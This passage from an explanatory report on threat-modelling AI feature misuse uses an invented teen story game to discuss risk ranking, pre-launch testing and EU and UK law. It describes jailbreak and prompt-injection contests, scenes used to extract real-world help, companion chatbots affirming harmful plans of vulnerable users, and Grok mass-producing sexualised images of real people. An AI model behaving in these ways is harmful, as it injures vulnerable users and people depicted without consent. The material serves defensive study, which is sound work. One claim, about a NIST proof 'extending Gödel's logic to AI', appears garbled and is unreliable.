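| Slur clip | 2 | 3 | 6 | 10 × 100 = 1,000 |

Multiplying severity by likelihood puts the swearing first on the team's list, although the other case does ten times as much harm. The scores only rank things in order. A 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product of two scores has no definite meaning. The 25 possible combinations also give only 14 different products, and a rare catastrophe (5 × 1) ties with a constant minor problem (1 × 5).

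Shostack makes a similar complaint about DREAD, a scoring scheme that Microsoft once added to its threat modelling. DREAD added up numbers without defining their scales, which risked making a judgement look like a calculation. Likelihood is also hard to score because nobody knows, before a feature exists, how many players will try to misuse it. The Shostack + Friends Blog criticises guidance that leaves this estimate to readers who may know no more than its writers.

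Microsoft's guidance keeps the two scores separate, using impact to rank risks and likelihood to decide what kind of response they need. A rare but severe failure may call for human review, while a frequent one needs automatic controls because no staff could keep up with it. This is a clear improvement, but ranking by impact alone favours the most frightening scenarios, and with enough imagination people can describe how almost any feature could lead to a death.

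McDermott and Fox insist on actual harm, so the team can write out each step between the feature and the injury and note which steps have evidence. Storyboat's team then sorts its cases into three bands: possible death or serious injury, lasting harm to an identifiable person, and everything else. Within each band, it orders the cases by how much harm the feature adds.

### Counting only the harm a feature adds

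Someone who misuses a feature might have done the same thing without it. A bully can already write cruel messages, and plenty of dangerous information can be found with a web search. Counting all the harm that passes through a feature therefore exaggerates its effect, but the feature still adds harm when people use it to do things they would not otherwise have bothered to do, or to do them more effectively.

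Suppose that *a* people would cause the harm anyway, doing h₀ each without the feature and h₁ each with it, and that another *b* people cause it only because the feature makes it easy:

**added harm = a(h₁ − h₀) + b·h₁**

Suppose 200 pupils a month would mock a classmate even without the game, each doing 2 units of harm by text message, or 3 if they use a convincing voice clip instead. Another 100 join in only because the game makes it easy. If all 300 use voice clips, the added harm is 200 × (3 − 2) + 100 × 3 = 500 units. The total harm done with the clips is 300 × 3 = 900 units, so a team that attributed all of it to the feature would overstate the feature's effect by 80%, while attributing none of it would leave out the 500 units the feature added.

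No team will know these numbers before launch, but a team can use the formula to decide what to ask. For dangerous information, it can measure the same model with and without the feature. It can also compare what the feature provides with what the person already has, such as a file they uploaded.

The comparison also has to reflect what the product's own users can get elsewhere. An adult might find a voice-copying tool in minutes, while a 13-year-old whose parents restrict downloads might have only Storyboat. A company should also be wary of discounting a feature's risk because competitors offer the same feature. If ten companies offer the same harmful function, each can argue that removing its own would change little, and all ten keep it.

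Sindre and Opdahl point out that the real cost of a function includes the protections the company must build against the misuse it enables. A function that is cheap to write and nice to have may not be worth keeping once the team adds that cost.

### Choosing a response

For the classmate's voice, an attack tree helps the team compare repairs. These times are invented:

- **Inside Storyboat:** write the character (5 minutes), adjust the voice (5 minutes) and get the clip out, either with the share button (1 minute) or by recording the speaker with a phone (3 minutes). The total is 5 + 5 + 1 = 11 minutes.
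- **With a separate audio tool:** 60 minutes.

Removing the share button lengthens the quickest route from 11 minutes to 13, which will stop nobody, while removing the adjustable voices lengthens it to 60. Players could still choose a dragon, robot or ghost voice, so the team drops the adjustable voices and keeps sharing.

| Order | Misuse case | Response | Signal that would reopen the decision |
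|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bad advice in a crisis | Change: every character gives the same crisis reply and points to human help | A report of a player harmed after such a chat, or a new model |
| 2 | Real help inside a scene | Limit: a separate check reads each finished reply, and lore can't alter its rules | Harmful compliance above the level measured at launch, or a working method published online |
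| 3 | School named in a story | Change: the game doesn't load memories into a story that the player may publish | One published story that contains a saved personal detail |
| 4 | A classmate's voice | Drop: replace adjustable voices with a few obviously fictional ones | Complaints about clips of real people |
| 5 | False age | Gate: darker themes depend on the age in the account, which no story can change | Younger players reaching those themes |
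| 6 | Slur clip | Monitor: count blocked words in speech, without staff reading private stories | The same trick appearing on many accounts |

Crisis advice ranks above real help because a web search can't replace a character that a lonely player has confided in for months. The school name ranks above the voice clip because Ada would not have told strangers where to find her without the game, whereas a bully could make the clip with other tools.

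Even without the voices, players can still write a cruel character in text, so Storyboat also needs a complaint form. The form should work without an account, since the classmate may never have installed the game. Freed and colleagues found that victims' attempts to protect themselves sometimes provoked worse abuse, so the notice that a character has been removed shouldn't reveal who complained.

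Naming a signal that would prompt a review keeps a decision from becoming permanent through neglect. Sindre and Opdahl describe a team that chooses a cheap defence because an attack seems unlikely, and then full instructions for the attack appear on a website. If the misuse case is on file, the team can raise its estimate of the risk and quickly find the parts of the design that depend on that estimate. NIST (2026) has also published a mathematical proof, extending Gödel's logic to AI, that supports continually monitoring and updating the security of AI systems. A signal can also support relaxing a restriction. If a year passes with almost no complaints about characters based on real people, the team might try a few more voices.

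### Evidence that threat modelling works

The evidence that threat modelling finds more problems comes mainly from the people who use it. Shostack reports that Microsoft's methods have been effective at finding flaws in product designs. When a reviewer asked for evidence that these were the right methods, Shostack replied, "I make no such claim", and argued only that they were useful. Shostack also left open which measurements would show that a threat model had made a product safer.

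When Sindre and Opdahl proposed misuse cases, they had tried them only on small examples, and they called for trials in industry. *Industrial experiences with Misuse Cases*, a thesis based on workshops and interviews with one software team, found the method easy to learn and use, with good results. This is encouraging, but a team can like a method that doesn't help it find more threats. None of this evidence compares teams that used threat modelling with similar teams that didn't. All of it concerns conventional software security, so it doesn't show whether the methods find more misuse of AI features.

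A company can gather some evidence of its own by dating and keeping its list. If Storyboat has 20 confirmed incidents in its first year and 12 of them match cases written before launch, the list covered 60% of the incidents. The team should also count the listed cases that never happened, because a list that included everything would cover 100% of incidents without helping anyone decide what to do.

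### The objection from hindsight

The six questions may fit past incidents so well because they were drawn from them. For example, anyone who knows about Tay can think to ask whether a feature has an audience. The fit therefore doesn't show that the questions would have prevented those incidents, or that they will find new cases.

EVE Online is better evidence that the exploit could have been foreseen. Players worked it out from the published reward formula, with no past incident of it to learn from. CCP had the same formula and knew far more about the game, so someone there could have worked it out too by asking who controlled the prices.

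Microsoft's team could have found the risk in Tay's repeat function with even less analysis. In the first step of the procedure, they would have recorded that anyone on Twitter could write the text and that a Microsoft account would post it publicly. They wouldn't have needed to predict which message board the pranksters would come from.

Other failures were much harder to foresee. Epic had prepared for players who would try to make Darth Vader swear, but an innocent question about slang still got past its defences. A team can identify a kind of harm without predicting the sentence that will cause it, and its defence can fail even when it expected the problem. Researchers also found, by measuring it, that a careless personality could weaken refusals about as much as an openly hostile one, which few reviewers would have guessed.

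## Testing before launch and what it can miss

The team behind Storyboat, the invented story game for teenagers, now has six misuse cases and a response to each. The team has to try each misuse case on the finished game to find out whether the responses work.

### From a misuse case to a test

To turn a misuse case into a test, the team has to add a starting state, limits on what the tester can do, and a rule for deciding whether the product failed. *GreyZone* (2026), a benchmark for automated red-teaming services, sets out similar details for 46 scenarios on ten real applications. It then looks for evidence of a violation in what the application did. For "real help inside a scene", Storyboat's test might look like this:

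| Part of the test | Storyboat's choice |
|---|---|
| Starting state | A two-week-old account with saved memories, a villainous character and a full lorebook |
| Tester | A simulated player who wants help that would work outside the story, and has 20 messages to get it |
| What is running | Everything a player would have, including the check on finished replies |
| Failure | Harmful compliance that reaches the player (threats between characters don't count) |
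| Harmless twin | The same scene with a request that matters only inside the story |
| Repeats | 200, because the model's replies vary |

A team can't work out how often its product will give harmful help from the safety scores that developers often publish for a model tested alone. Suppose the model alone gives harmful help 2% of the time, but a villain in a long scene raises this to 40%. If the filter stops nine in ten of those replies, harmful help still reaches the player 4% of the time. If the filter is worse at judging fiction and stops only six in ten, the figure is 16%. The team can find which part is responsible by repeating the test without the lorebook, without the character, and without the filter.

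### Recent tests of character products

Some recent studies have tested live apps, with a language model playing the user. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) tested Replika, an app that offers an AI friend or romantic partner. Its nine simulated users had depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress or an eating disorder, or belonged to the misogynistic incel community. Each first spent about 40 exchanges getting acquainted with the app's companion, because such apps can behave differently on a new account. The researchers then ran 25 risky scenarios of up to 15 turns each.

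Without any jailbreak, 15.2% of Replika's replies and 35.7% of Character.AI's were harmful. Replika supported or echoed the user in 90.9% of its replies. This is pleasant in ordinary conversation, but when the user announced a risky intention, 71.8% of these supportive replies were harmful. For example, Replika promised to support a user with an eating disorder who planned to go a day without food.

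These rates are rough. Another model labelled the replies as harmful or harmless, and its labels matched a human's on 86.8% of a sample of 250. But about 85% of Replika's replies were harmless, so labelling every reply harmless would have matched almost as often on a sample with the same mix.

In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) simulated six people at two stages of a suicidal crisis, thinking about suicide and planning it. They ran 960 conversations of 20 turns on eight versions of deployed products. A model flagged harmful behaviour, such as agreeing with hopeless beliefs or discouraging professional care. Companion apps averaged 15.1 flags per conversation, compared with 5.0 for general chatbots. Grok 4.3 raised the general chatbots' average with 12.0 flags, while the other three averaged about 2.7.

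Three of the eight versions were a friend, a bully and a therapist, all Character.AI characters running on the same model. The bully drew the most flags, but the therapist was the most likely to draw at least five. It did so in 92.5% of conversations, against 86.7% for the bully and 85.0% for the friend. A team that tested only its nastiest character would have missed the therapist's higher rate. Recognising a crisis wasn't enough to make a chatbot safe. Grok recognised the danger in 85.0% of its conversations but drew at least five flags in 82.5%.

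As outsiders, the researchers couldn't test Character.AI's model without the product around it, as the company could, so they couldn't tell whether the harm came from the model's training, the instructions or the design. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the flags, but they didn't check how the judging model applied them to the conversations.

#### Longer conversations

*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models playing companion characters in 1,300 situations. Another model played the user and pushed for a particular kind of harm, which the tested model was not told. The setup had no app memory or filter, so it tested models in character rather than whole products.

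| Length of conversation | Unsafe conversations |
|---|---|
| 1 turn | 9.80% |
| 3 turns | 19.71% |
| 5 turns | 25.08% |
| 7 turns | 28.14% |

Having more chances to fail could account for the whole rise in unsafe conversations, and it is a simpler explanation than the models weakening as a conversation goes on. Of the seven-turn conversations that became unsafe, 16.42% did so at the first reply, which is about 4.6% of all seven-turn conversations (0.1642 × 28.14%). If every reply had the same 4.6% chance of being unsafe, about 28% of conversations would be unsafe by the seventh reply (1 − 0.954⁷), which matches the result. Under either explanation, a test of first replies would miss most of the failures.

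In *Adversarial Stress Testing of Role-Playing Language Agents using Multi-Agent Evaluation*, Shouqi, Nazly and colleagues (2026) tested how different kinds of pressure affected a model playing a health assistant, a customer support agent or a financial adviser. Another model questioned it, and a judging program scored the ten-turn conversation. Overall scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.17 to 0.20 lower when the questioner could use six tactics, including emotional manipulation and challenges to the character's authority, than when it only tried to pull the character out of its role. By the researchers' formula, the health assistant's rule violations rose from about two in ten replies to about six.

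Violations became much more common after the sixth turn. But the questioner favoured its milder tactics in the first three turns, so the increase may reflect stronger tactics as well as longer conversations. The study is small, uses older models and scores replies largely by matching keywords, but it still gives a team good reason to test several kinds of pressure.

#### Harms that an overall score hides

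A model that is safe on average can still be unsafe in particular situations. GPT-5.6 Luna was the safest model in *CompanionSafe*, with an average of 3.80% of its conversations unsafe, but the rate was 27.00% for situations about infidelity.

Filters have similar gaps. Liao, Li and colleagues gave Llama Guard their list of harms and measured how well it recognised each one. Its F1 score was zero for disregard, control, manipulation and infidelity. A filter they trained on failures from their own tests scored 78 out of 100 on control but 24 on disregard. A company that buys a general filter should therefore test it on every harm in its threat model, particularly those that involve no forbidden subject.

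### What simulated users can stand in for

Simulated users let a team run the same 200 conversations before and after a model update and compare the results. They also let the team test without exposing real users, such as distressed teenagers, to an untested product.

Simulated users are less reliable as a picture of real people. Juneja and Lomidze had a clinical psychologist review the descriptions of their simulated users. The simulated users then filled in standard psychological questionnaires and scored in the severe or clinical range. This shows that the model follows its description, but not that someone with post-traumatic stress would write those messages. A real person might mention a problem once, in slang, and come back to it a month later. Even the longest of these tests, on Replika, ran for only 186 exchanges per simulated user, which reveals little about someone who has talked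 to the same character every night for a year.

The failure rates also depend on which model plays the user. Liao, Li and colleagues chose Gemini 3.8 Flash because, of the models they tried, it drew out the most failures. This is sensible for finding weaknesses, but it means 28.14% is not an estimate of how often real conversations go wrong.

Finally, a simulated user looks for the misuse its instructions describe. One told to test for manipulation won't discover that players can make a character sound like a classmate, because it doesn't have a real player's motives, such as impressing followers or acting on a grudge against someone at school. A company needs people with their own aims to find misuse that the instructions don't cover.

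### Players as testers

Researchers and companies have enlisted such people through public games and contests. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes HackAPrompt, a contest in which competitors tried to make a model abandon its task and produce a set phrase or a hidden key. In the *Tensor Trust* game (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023), each player has a bank account protected by a language model, and players break into one another's accounts by writing messages to the model. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) covers Gandalf, a game in which players try to get a secret password out of a model that has stronger defences at each level.

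Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs cash-prize contests sponsored by leading AI companies. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that covered 22 models, some of them not yet released. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest in which competitors hid instructions in emails, files and web pages that an AI agent would read.

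| Contest or game | Participants | Attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt, 2023 | Over 2,800 | Over 600,000 | Competitors solved nine of ten challenges within days |
| Tensor Trust, June 2023 to February 2024 | 3,244 attackers | 415,644 | 7.9% succeeded |
| Gandalf trial, October to November 2024 | 15,448 | 279,675 | Between 2.9% and 6.4% of those who played the hardest level beat it |
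| Gray Swan, March to April 2025 | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million | Over 62,000 successes |
| Gray Swan's hidden-instruction contest | 464 | About 272,000 | 8,648 successes |

The organisers of HackAPrompt had followed the best practice of the time and believed their challenges were robust. Competitors solved all but one, which restricted them to emojis and may have no solution.

Gandalf's designers took attacks from the game and ran each one against three separate defences: a check for certain words, a check by a second model, and detailed instructions in the system prompt. Only 14.5% of the attacks failed against all three, so each defence was catching some that the others missed. This supports combining different kinds of check, as Storyboat does with rules for its characters and a filter on finished replies.

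In Gray Swan's 2025 contest, attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, especially those from the same company, so switching suppliers may not fix a known problem. In the hidden-instruction contest, the number of successful attacks kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts until the end, so the competitors evidently hadn't run out of failures to find.

#### What the games showed about copying

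The game Tensor Trust shows players the full text of every attack on their account so they can improve their defences. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found that players also used this record to attack others. Within a week, players reused 10.0% of the attacks that had beaten them, and 0.03% of comparable attacks that were circulating but had never reached them. Players who were already attacking others did most of the copying, and most of it happened within a day.

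After a breach, 78% of the players who returned within a week changed their defence, and similar attacks then worked less often. Chen and colleagues suggest that security tools could describe a technique without showing the full text. That may suit public notices, but engineers need the full text to reproduce and fix a problem.

#### How contests differ from game betas

All of these contests gave players a goal that someone had already thought of, so they show whether people can break a known rule rather than which rules a product lacks. Two developments reduce this limitation slightly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week Gray Swan bounty on working agent products. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) covers exercises that recruited more widely, including a US government pilot open to any adult resident and a Singapore challenge on cultural bias across nine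 countries.

Game studios look for unplanned uses in another way. In a closed beta, invited players try an unfinished game. On a public test server, players try the next update in a separate copy of the game. Both groups can mostly play as they like, so they may do something the studio never considered.

A beta can miss exploits, though, because players who hope to profit from one may keep quiet about it, as in EVE Online. Storyboat also can't delete the screenshots people take during a beta, whereas a game studio can wipe its test server and any fortunes players made there. Storyboat could turn off public sharing and saved audio during the beta, then test those two features with adult volunteers who have agreed to be the targets.

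### The arithmetic of rare failures

Even a large test can miss a rare failure. If each attempt has a chance *p* of failing, and the attempts are independent, then:

**chance that *n* attempts reveal at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

Suppose Storyboat runs 10,000 attempts and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were 3 in 10,000, the team would still see no failures about 5% of the time, because (1 − 0.0003)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The team can therefore say only that the rate is probably below 3 in 10,000, by the usual standard of 95% confidence.

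Now suppose the true rate is 1 in 50,000:

| Situation | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Test with 10,000 attempts | 1 − (1 − 1/50,000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | About an 18% chance of finding the failure |
| Test with 150,000 attempts | 1 − (1 − 1/50,000)¹⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | About a 95% chance |
| First day, with a million attempts | 1,000,000 / 50,000 | About 20 failures |
| 2,000 people copy a route that works half the time | 2,000 × 0.5 | 1,000 failures |

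The test would probably miss a failure that 20 people run into on the first day. If one of them posts a method that others can repeat, copying produces 50 times as many failures as chance did. The number of copiers is invented, and Tensor Trust is a poor guide to it because that game rewarded people for attacking. But the calculation shows why a team should consider how easily others could repeat a failure, as well as how often it happens.

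#### Why attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that each attempt is an independent random sample of everything users might do, but testers' attempts are usually much more alike than such samples would be. Suppose a failure occurs half the time with one phrasing in 25,000 and never with the rest, so the overall rate is again 1 in 50,000. A test that tries 10,000 different phrasings once each has the same 18% chance of finding it. A test that tries 100 phrasings 100 times each has only about a 0.4% chance, because it almost certainly won't include the phrasing that fails. If neither test finds the failure, both can truthfully report 10,000 attempts with no failures.

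Users' attempts aren't independent either, because users learn from refusals, copy one another and return to whatever nearly worked. Dziemian and colleagues note that a small number of skilled competitors probably had a disproportionate influence on their results. A launch could produce far more than 20 failures if it attracts a few such people, or none if it draws little attention.

The team is more likely to find failures if it spreads the same number of attempts across more characters, subjects and writing styles. It should also report how many distinct situations it tried. Repeating an attempt is still useful for measuring how consistently a known failure occurs.

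### Planning for what testing misses

If some failures will only appear after launch, the company has to limit the harm they can do. One way is a *staged release*, which gives a feature to a small share of users and then to more. With 1% of users, Storyboat would see about 10,000 attempts a day instead of a million. At a failure rate of 1 in 50,000, the first failure would take five days on average to appear, so the team would learn very little from a first day without failures.

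The benefit is greater once people start copying a posted method. If the same 2,000 people want to try it but only 1% of them have the feature, 20 can try it and about ten succeed. The keenest copiers would look for early access, so both numbers would probably be higher. Choosing early users at random helps with this and is also more informative than inviting only the company's most loyal customers.

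The company also needs a separate off switch for each feature. If players find a way to misuse the voices, Storyboat should be able to turn off audio without closing the game or losing anyone's stories. Staff should test the switch before launch, and someone who can use it without calling a meeting has to be on duty. A clip of Fortnite's Darth Vader swearing was circulating within 90 minutes of launch, so the switch would be of little use if it needed approval from one executive who might be asleep.

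The arithmetic can help set a *target time to repair*. If the 2,000 copiers arrive evenly over ten hours, 200 people try the method each hour and the product fails 100 times. Turning the feature off after one hour would allow 100 failures, and waiting six hours would allow 600. Either number might be tolerable for a rude joke, but a single failure may be too many if it could kill someone. Being able to turn the feature off quickly doesn't make it reasonable to launch with a known weakness of that kind. Turning a feature off also gives the team time to make a proper repair, which it should test on reworded versions of the reported exchange.

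None of this starts until someone tells the company about a problem, so a reporting channel should be easy to reach from any reply. With the user's permission, the report should include the character, lore and memories that were in the context, because a screenshot may not contain enough for staff to reproduce the problem.

*Rewards for finders* give people a reason to report a failure privately before posting it. Soon after Tensor Trust opened, its leading players were repeatedly using the same attacks on weakly defended accounts, and Toyer and colleagues had to change the rules to encourage variety. Paying for each success would invite the same behaviour, so Storyboat should pay for new methods, and pay more for those that could do serious harm. Gray Swan's 2025 contest offered prizes for the first success against a target as well as for the total number of successes.

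A company that runs a contest must also decide what to do with the results. Dziemian and colleagues gave each AI company the attacks on its own models and on open models, and gave the full data to two government institutes. They published only 95 attacks, all of which had worked on an open model but on none of the closed ones.

### What testing costs

More testing delays launch. Suppose Storyboat runs the 150,000 conversations needed for a 95% chance of finding a 1-in-50,000 failure, and an automatic judge marks 1% as suspicious. Reading those 1,500 conversations at ten minutes each would take one person 250 hours, or more than six weeks of full-time work. A new model would require another round. It makes sense to save tests of this size for the most serious misuse cases.

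Testing can also lead to *over-refusal*, because a team that measures only failures will keep tightening its defences. Pfister and colleagues found that strict instructions in the system prompt made replies to harmless messages shorter and changed their content, even when the model didn't refuse. A team that only counted refusals would miss that damage. Storyboat's harmless twins would help to reveal it if someone also judged the quality of the replies.

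In Pfister and colleagues' analysis, ending a session after three blocked messages stopped 75% of the attacks that had got past every separate check. The same rule could also end long, harmless stories early. If a filter wrongly blocks 2% of harmless messages, independently of one another, a harmless story of 50 messages has about an 8% chance of being blocked at least three times. Instead of ending the session, Storyboat could pause the scene and let the player continue from an earlier point.

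Testing can also distress the people who do it. Simulated users spare volunteers from acting out a crisis, but staff still read the worst transcripts. Juneja and Lomidze held regular check-ins and debriefings for their team and let people rotate away from the most distressing scenarios. HackAPrompt avoided much of the problem by asking competitors to produce a harmless phrase. Storyboat can do the same when it tests whether players can override a character's rules, but not when it tests the reply to a player in crisis, because someone has to read what the character wrote. The game's players are 13 to 17 and shouldn't have that job, so the company will need adults who know how teenagers talk, and should plan their hours and support before testing begins.

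## Legal duties to assess a feature before release

Storyboat's developers chose to examine their features before launch. In the European Union, the largest online services have a legal duty to do something similar. Skipping the assessment is a breach even if the feature never hurts anyone.

### Article 34 of the Digital Services Act

The duty to assess a feature before release comes from Article 34 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (DSA, 2022). It covers *systemic risks*, which include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, children, and people's physical and mental well-being.

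These risks can come from the design of a service or "from the use made of" it, so a company can't excuse itself by arguing that a feature worked correctly and only its users misbehaved. The article also requires companies to consider deliberate manipulation of the service and how quickly illegal material could spread.

A company must carry out the assessment every year, and again before it releases functions "likely to have a critical impact" on the risks. The Act doesn't define a critical impact, so the company is the first to decide whether its own launch needs an assessment. The European Commission, which enforces these rules, can overrule the company, but it may not hear of a feature until people are using it.

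Article 34 applies only to online platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large, meaning they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. The company must then reduce the risks it finds, if necessary by changing the design, and pay for a yearly independent audit. The DSA Observatory's *The wait is (almost) over! First risk assessment and audit reports* explains that the company publishes the reports within three months of receiving the audit. It may remove confidential material.

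A breach can cost up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, or about 22 days of revenue. *Europe's Summer of Digital Services Act Enforcement Targets Platform Design* (Chapman, 2026) puts Meta's revenue at $650 million a day, so its maximum fine would be around $14 billion.

### TikTok Lite

The Commission first used the pre-launch duty against a rewards scheme. In April 2024, TikTok released a smaller version of its app, TikTok Lite, in France and Spain. Users earned points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, and could exchange the points for rewards such as Amazon vouchers.

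On 22 April, the Commission opened proceedings because it suspected that TikTok had launched the scheme without first assessing its risks, particularly addiction among children. It also threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them itself two days later, and in August it made a binding commitment to withdraw the scheme from the EU and not to replace it with an equivalent.

The concern about TikTok Lite was over its intended use rather than misuse. The case shows that the duty can get a feature removed within days. But the case ended in a commitment, so the Commission never ruled on whether TikTok had broken the law, and other companies learned little about what counts as a critical impact.

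### Grok's image editing on X

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on X, the social network xAI owns. Users could ask the account to alter a photograph, and Grok would post the result publicly. In late December 2025, people began asking it to undress women and children in real photographs or put them in sexual poses.

*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and over 4.4 million in the nine days after, about 14 times as many.

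#### Estimating the number of images

Conger and colleagues' newspaper, the New York Times, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, made separate estimates of how many were sexualised:

| | New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000, posted from 1 to 7 January | A random 20,000, from 29 December to about 8 January |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women or children, including people in underwear or swimwear |
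| Share of images | At least 41% | 65% |
| Total used for the estimate | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Estimated number | At least 1.8 million | About 3 million |

The Times used one AI model to find images containing women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then had people check a selection. CCDH also used AI to help sort its sample, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Much of the gap between the estimates probably comes from differences in what the two organizations counted.

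CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, which gives the estimate for the whole period:

**101 / 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 23,000**

Because the sample contained so few cases, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 through chance alone, even if every label was right. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* adds that CCDH did not look at the original photographs or the requests, or determine whether anyone had consented. The three million may therefore include pictures that adults made of themselves, as Musk did, and the figure doesn't show how many people were harmed. Still, even the lower estimate is very large, and some of the women depicted wrote on X that they had never given permission.

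#### Why this was feature misuse

Users could make these images without breaking into X. They gave Grok a photograph and a few words, and its software allowed the request. X's policy also failed, because X said it had zero tolerance for non-consensual nudity while its own chatbot was producing it.

Tools for making such images already existed, but they took more effort to find and use. In the 4chan forums that Medeiros and colleagues studied, people who asked others for an image almost never got one. On X, the software itself answered requests, and everyone reading the conversation could see the results.

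Posting the result publicly made the feature more harmful. It humiliated the person in the photograph before an audience, rewarded the person who had asked, and showed everyone who saw the exchange how to do the same. A private editing tool would still have allowed abuse, but other users would not have learned the method from each image.

An assessor could have foreseen much of this without predicting what people would type. The first step in the threat modelling procedure described earlier is to record who supplies the input and who sees the output. In this case, anyone could supply a stranger's photograph, and anyone on X could see Grok's output.

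### X's changes and the Commission's case

On 8 January, X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. But having a subscription doesn't mean that the person in the photograph has consented. The following week, X announced that nobody could use the account to create images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis.

Conger and colleagues found that Grok then refused most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. As with Epic's repairs to Darth Vader, blocking the best-known examples left close variations available. The restrictions also did not cover Grok's separate app, which reportedly still undressed people in photographs, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

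On 26 January, the European Commission opened formal proceedings against X. Its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists two questions about Grok: whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding it to the platform, and whether X sent the Commission a separate risk assessment before deploying functions with a critical impact. The second question concerns the same duty that was at issue in the TikTok Lite case.

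The Commission had still not decided the case when *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reviewed it on 3 December. It had already fined X €120 million under the DSA in December 2025, but for other breaches, including misleading blue checkmarks. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the US government is supporting X's court challenge to that fine, so any penalty over Grok would probably also meet political resistance.

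Vergnolle found that X's first three annual risk reports never mentioned Grok as a possible risk, although X had built it into the platform. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Article 34 covers systems related to a service as well as the service itself. Vergnolle concludes that Grok is either part of X or a related system, though X might argue that it is a separate product, and wants the Commission to state clearly that platforms can't leave such products out of their risk assessments.

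X accepts in its 2026 report that AI features can make "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). But it mostly treats this as a risk from images made elsewhere and brought to X, which is a strange emphasis after the events of January.

### The ban on nudification tools

The EU has since banned AI tools for undressing people in photographs, under an amendment to its AI Act that took effect on 2 December 2026. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* lists three prohibited acts:

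- putting an AI system on the EU market for the purpose of creating such content;
- putting one on the market without reasonable safety measures to prevent it;
- using a system to create such content, as a deployer.

The rule on safety measures matters most for feature misuse because it can apply to a general image editor that nobody designed for undressing people. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) lists safe prompt design and abuse detection as possible measures. Unlike Article 34, the ban has no minimum number of users, so it also covers small companies. But the AI Act doesn't count someone acting in a purely personal capacity as a deployer, so any liability for a teenager who digitally undresses a classmate in a photograph would come from other laws.

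Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the ban may be hard to enforce. While lawmakers were completing it, a national regulator told Tech Policy Press that the EU had not fully settled how authorities would divide enforcement (*EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*). The day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). One day is too soon to judge the law, but sites built for nudification have little reason to comply voluntarily.

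*EU ban on sexualised AI deepfakes takes effect* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the Commission has also asked Apple, Google and Meta how they stop such apps from spreading on their platforms. This could be more effective than pursuing each site, since an app removed from the main app stores loses an easy way to reach customers.

### ChatGPT and Roblox

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine, and Reddit and Roblox very large platforms, under the Digital Services Act. Roblox lets people publish their own games for others to play. The three services have until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026).

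They will then have to assess their risks every year and before releasing functions likely to have a critical impact. They will also need independent audits and an internal compliance team. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) points out that AI companies could find the pre-release duty especially demanding because they change their models and features so often, and that they have little guidance to follow.

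ChatGPT can be called a search engine because the Commission describes it as a hybrid service that can search the web as well as converse. It is not yet clear how fully the assessments will cover features that have little to do with searching, such as saved memory. A narrow reading would leave out some of the features most likely to affect a vulnerable user, although Article 34 lists mental well-being among the risks.

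The threshold depends on how many people use a service, not on how dangerous it is. In Wei and colleagues' tests, character platforms gave unsafe answers far more often than general-purpose models, but a character platform with 10 million EU users would have no duty under Article 34. Storyboat probably wouldn't either. A threshold based on size makes some sense, because a flaw in a huge service can hurt more people, but it leaves many persona and roleplay products to other laws.

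### The UK duty and the EU code of practice

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 covers many of those smaller products. Section 9 requires a service to carry out a further assessment of illegal content before making "any significant change" to its design or operation. If children are likely to use the service, section 11 imposes a similar duty concerning harm to them. Both sections apply to services of any size on which users can encounter one another's content. Other sections impose similar duties on search services.

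Ofcom, the UK regulator, has said that this includes services where users create chatbots and make them available to others. Storyboat's public characters would bring it under the Act. If the game added adjustable voices, its developers would have to consider whether that was a significant change and, if so, finish the assessment before release. Ofcom's investigation of X over Grok, opened on 12 January 2026, covers whether X carried out this kind of reassessment.

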